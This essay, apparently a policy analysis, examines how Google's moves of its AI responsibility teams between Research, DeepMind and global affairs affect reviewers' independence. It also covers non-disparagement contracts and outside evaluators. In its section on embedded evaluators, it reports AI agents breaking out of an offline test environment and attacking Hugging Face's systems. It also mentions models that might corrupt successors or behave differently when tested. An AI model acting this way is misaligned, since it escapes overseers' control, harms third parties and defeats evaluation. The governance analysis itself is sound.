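The clearest changes since April 2024 are the content red team's growth, the launch software and the central risk reviews. The last two concern applications, which Google reviews outside DeepMind. If a staff reorganization contributed to either, it was more likely RESIN's earlier move to Trust and Safety than the April 2024 transfer. The researchers who joined DeepMind may well have helped design tests for Gemini, but in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card Google credits only "internal safety, security, and responsibility teams".

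## What the move meant for the reviewers' independence

The Responsible AI teams that transferred came under Hassabis, who also ran the unit that built Gemini. That could affect their independence, meaning their ability to examine a model, object to it, escalate objections and publish their findings without depending on the people whose work they reviewed.

Before the move, Croak's group had no known authority over releases, so its independence probably meant having its own managers and some freedom to choose its research questions.

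### The argument for putting reviewers with the builders

Pichai wanted the teams close to where Google builds its models. A detailed explanation of why early access matters comes from Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo was writing about outside testers, who until recently often saw a model only shortly before its release. Most of its reasoning applies equally to a company's own reviewers:

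- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before the public gets it. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt its successor.
- Many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.
- A model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently.

In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment that had no internet access and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Apollo wrote that tests of the final model could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

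Google DeepMind has advertised for an "emerging impacts manager" who would work closely with technical teams to consider the possible effects of their research, assess how safely models perform, and advise the Responsibility and Safety Council.

A reviewer who sees a fault early may still be overruled, as reportedly happened with Bard. Reviewers who have spent months helping to improve a model may also find it harder to oppose its release. Google tries to limit this problem by having a group outside the model development team run some of the safety tests, though it is unclear whether that group's managers are also responsible for release dates.

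### The argument for keeping them apart

Many large companies use the "three lines" model of risk management. Operating staff manage the risks of their own work, risk and compliance specialists set standards and challenge the operating staff, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

In this scheme, a researcher who helps Gemini's developers correct a biased answer belongs with the operating staff. Someone else has to decide whether the correction is good enough, and that person should not work for an executive who will get the blame if the model is late.

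By 2024, DeepMind's leaders had good reason to care about release dates. In early 2023, Alphabet announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for investments with less immediate impact, because other Google businesses were using DeepMind's technology (Fortune, 2023). The merger that spring made Hassabis responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT.

Separation has its own weakness, because reviewers outside a unit depend on that unit to show them its work. According to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, apparently a copy of a WIRED article, RESIN's review was largely voluntary, while every Google project had to go through a privacy review. The article also credits RESIN with stopping the release of image generators and of voice synthesis algorithms that people could have used for deepfakes. This is stronger evidence than the Imagen case that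 the team could block a release, at least when someone brought it a project. Making review compulsory may therefore matter more than the reviewers' place in the organization.

The two arguments mostly concern different jobs, since people who find and fix faults need to be near the developers and those who approve a release need some distance from them. Croak's group mainly did research and gave advice, so moving part of it into DeepMind probably reduced the reviewers' independence less than moving a team of formal reviewers would have. Google had also just put most of RESIN's reviewers in Trust and Safety, outside DeepMind. Independence was weakest in the review of the models themselves, because DeepMind both built and checked them.

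### Reactions in 2024

Much of the press coverage in April 2024, including Reuters (2024) and Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*, repeated Pichai's reason for the move. Reuters and Robson (2024), in *Google merges DeepMind and Research teams in latest AI push*, both mentioned growing concern about AI safety and calls for regulation. Robson described the merger of the model-building teams as Google's latest attempt to catch up in generative AI.

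The Decoder reported in *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models* that the Responsible AI team would "play a larger role in developing new models", a slightly stronger claim than Pichai had made. If this was right, the researchers would gain influence over Gemini but also share responsibility for its success, which could make it harder for them to judge it impartially.

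In June 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek reported on strains inside the merged unit. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, two people said the pressure had begun to cause fatigue and that Gemini's problems had made it worse. Hassabis told Bloomberg he was learning more about launching products, while Google's product teams were getting used to a technology that "behaves differently". This is only indirect evidence about the reviewers, but it suggests that their new chief was spending more time on launches just as they joined him.

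### Kavukcuoglu takes over DeepMind

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit as a senior vice president. Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini's development, frontier AI research and the Gemini app. One executive was therefore responsible for Google's main models, its best-known product built on them and, for the next few weeks, a large team that looked for faults in the models.

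Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), his "primary focus" was "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap". He also called for "absolute intention and velocity".

Kavukcuoglu had reason to hurry because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. The engineers Nolan interviewed blamed the delays on Google's failure to give coding enough priority, so the missed deadlines are not evidence that safety reviewers held the model back. But a reviewer who wanted more time for tests that August would have been asking Kavukcuoglu to accept another delay.

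Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence from the rest of the company. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

### The 2026 transfer to global affairs

Three weeks later, Erin Woo reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs. Woo had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to Drecksler (2026), in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*. The move was due in early September, as part of a wider reorganization that brought DeepMind closer to the rest of Google.

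The team tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects on users. It presumably belonged to Helen King's responsibility organization.

Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of the Gemini teams' work. Blueprint for Free Speech, citing the Journal's report, said they feared that less access would make it hard to ask the right research questions. According to DIGITIMES, they also worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

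The refusals suggest that Google wanted to move the whole team, though it may just have needed to keep enough people for the testing. Either way, the staff who asked were willing to change jobs to stay near the developers.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would help them better inform the safety of its models and products. This has some merit. Trust and Safety was part of global affairs in early 2024, and if it still is, the people who test models for weapons risks will now work in the same organization as the people who handle abuse of finished products. They could compare findings more easily and avoid repeating tests.

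Placing a team in global affairs is hard to reconcile with the reason Pichai gave for the 2024 move, because Google now emphasized being close to other reviewers rather than to the developers. Both could be useful, but if working alongside the developers was as valuable as Pichai suggested, Google needed to explain how the team would keep its access to them.

Under the three lines model, moving reviewers out of the unit that builds the AI models should make them more independent. The staff expected the opposite, partly because the leaders of their new unit, global affairs, also run Google's lobbying and so have an interest in how research looks to governments. For example, a finding that a chatbot harms some of its users could strengthen the case for a law that Google's lobbyists oppose. A compliance department or an internal audit team reporting to the board would not have the same conflict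 of interest.

Some of RESIN's members had a similar worry when Google moved the team into global affairs in 2022. They feared the change would bias their work, while Google said it would bring "more centralized governance across all Google product areas". The record since then is mixed, because the number of reviews grew but Google later split the team up.

Nobody has established that the 2026 transfer, which looks like a reversal of the 2024 one, involved the same people. DeepMind had its own responsibility staff long before researchers arrived from Google Research, and testing for weapons risks has little in common with what Croak's group was known for. The research on chatbot users is closer to her group's work, so some of the 90 could be former Google Research staff, but the number is unknown and could be zero. The accounts by Drecksler, DIGITIMES and Blueprint for Free Speech date from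 before the 2026 transfer was due to happen, so they aren't evidence that it went ahead as planned.

### Objecting in public

Many of DeepMind's British employees had signed contracts that barred them from criticizing Google for life. A reviewer bound by such a contract could resign after being overruled, but could not publicly criticize Google without breaching it. The Washington Post reported on the clauses on 3 November 2026, and dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of them (Walker, 2026, *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life*). *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an anonymous employee who said that the public "deserves to know" about possible harms, and that people often learn of them only when staff speak up.

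The dispute followed the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who objected to Google's military work. Before she left, a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, in a team meeting. She said the company deleted articles she shared internally if they contained the word "genocide", citing a ban on "aggressive language". Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a Google executive then told British staff the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticize the company.

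Google has also removed the lifetime restriction from new contracts, and it says employees can raise safety concerns through internal channels. Employees want the restriction removed from existing contracts too, since a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to withdraw than a change to the text. British law protects some whistleblowers, but only for certain kinds of disclosure.

It is unclear how many responsibility staff signed such a clause, or whether it applied to anyone who came from Google Research. The clause did not silence everyone. Nolan reported that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the restrictions in Google's April 2026 contract with the Pentagon "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, tried for months to change the company's position from inside and asked Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist, for help. He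 resigned in June. Neither case was about a reviewer's verdict on a model, but Turner's shows that access to senior people does not guarantee results.

### The three locations compared

| | Google Research | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Relied on cooperation with product teams; access to unreleased Gemini models unknown | Close to Gemini's developers | Staff expected less access; actual terms unknown |
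| Reporting line | Manyika, who reports to Pichai | Hassabis until August 2026, then Kavukcuoglu; both under Pichai | Leaders of lobbying and public policy |
| Power to stop a launch | None known | A DeepMind forum approves model releases; the responsibility team's vote in it, if any, is unknown | Unknown; RESIN reportedly stopped some releases |
| Freedom to publish | Published research; approval rules unclear | Published research; some British staff under lifetime bans on criticism | Unknown |

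DeepMind probably gave reviewers the best view of the models, while global affairs keeps them furthest from Gemini's release dates. The biggest gap in the table is about the power to stop a launch. RESIN's record helps only a little there, because some of the releases it stopped may date from before its move to global affairs.

The reviewers' independence also depends a lot on whether King stays co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council, a role she held in March 2026. If she moved with the team and stayed co-chair, one of the council's two leaders would no longer work for the head of DeepMind, which could make the council more willing to object. If she gave up the role, the 90 people in global affairs might have no senior representative in the unit whose models they test.

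### Outside evaluators

All three locations are inside Google, so reviewers in any of them depend on the company for their jobs. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies with some or most of the access employees have. Google does not appear to have made a similar announcement.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate, which would rule out many technology employees. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organizations in November. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but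 may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Google has given outsiders more limited access. It was one of four developers that gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study of how AI agents might misbehave inside the companies building them. The assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered a single month. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners. The test keeps the outsiders' questions confidential so that later models cannot be trained on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but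 it does not show the testers how Google develops or supervises its models.

Researchers at GovAI, which studies AI governance, think outside assessors need that view. Their *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. Google's responsibility staff could benefit from the same protections, whichever part of the company they work in.

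Google may soon have to offer more. In September 2026 Pichai signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards (IANS, *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December Google and the five other signatories agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).
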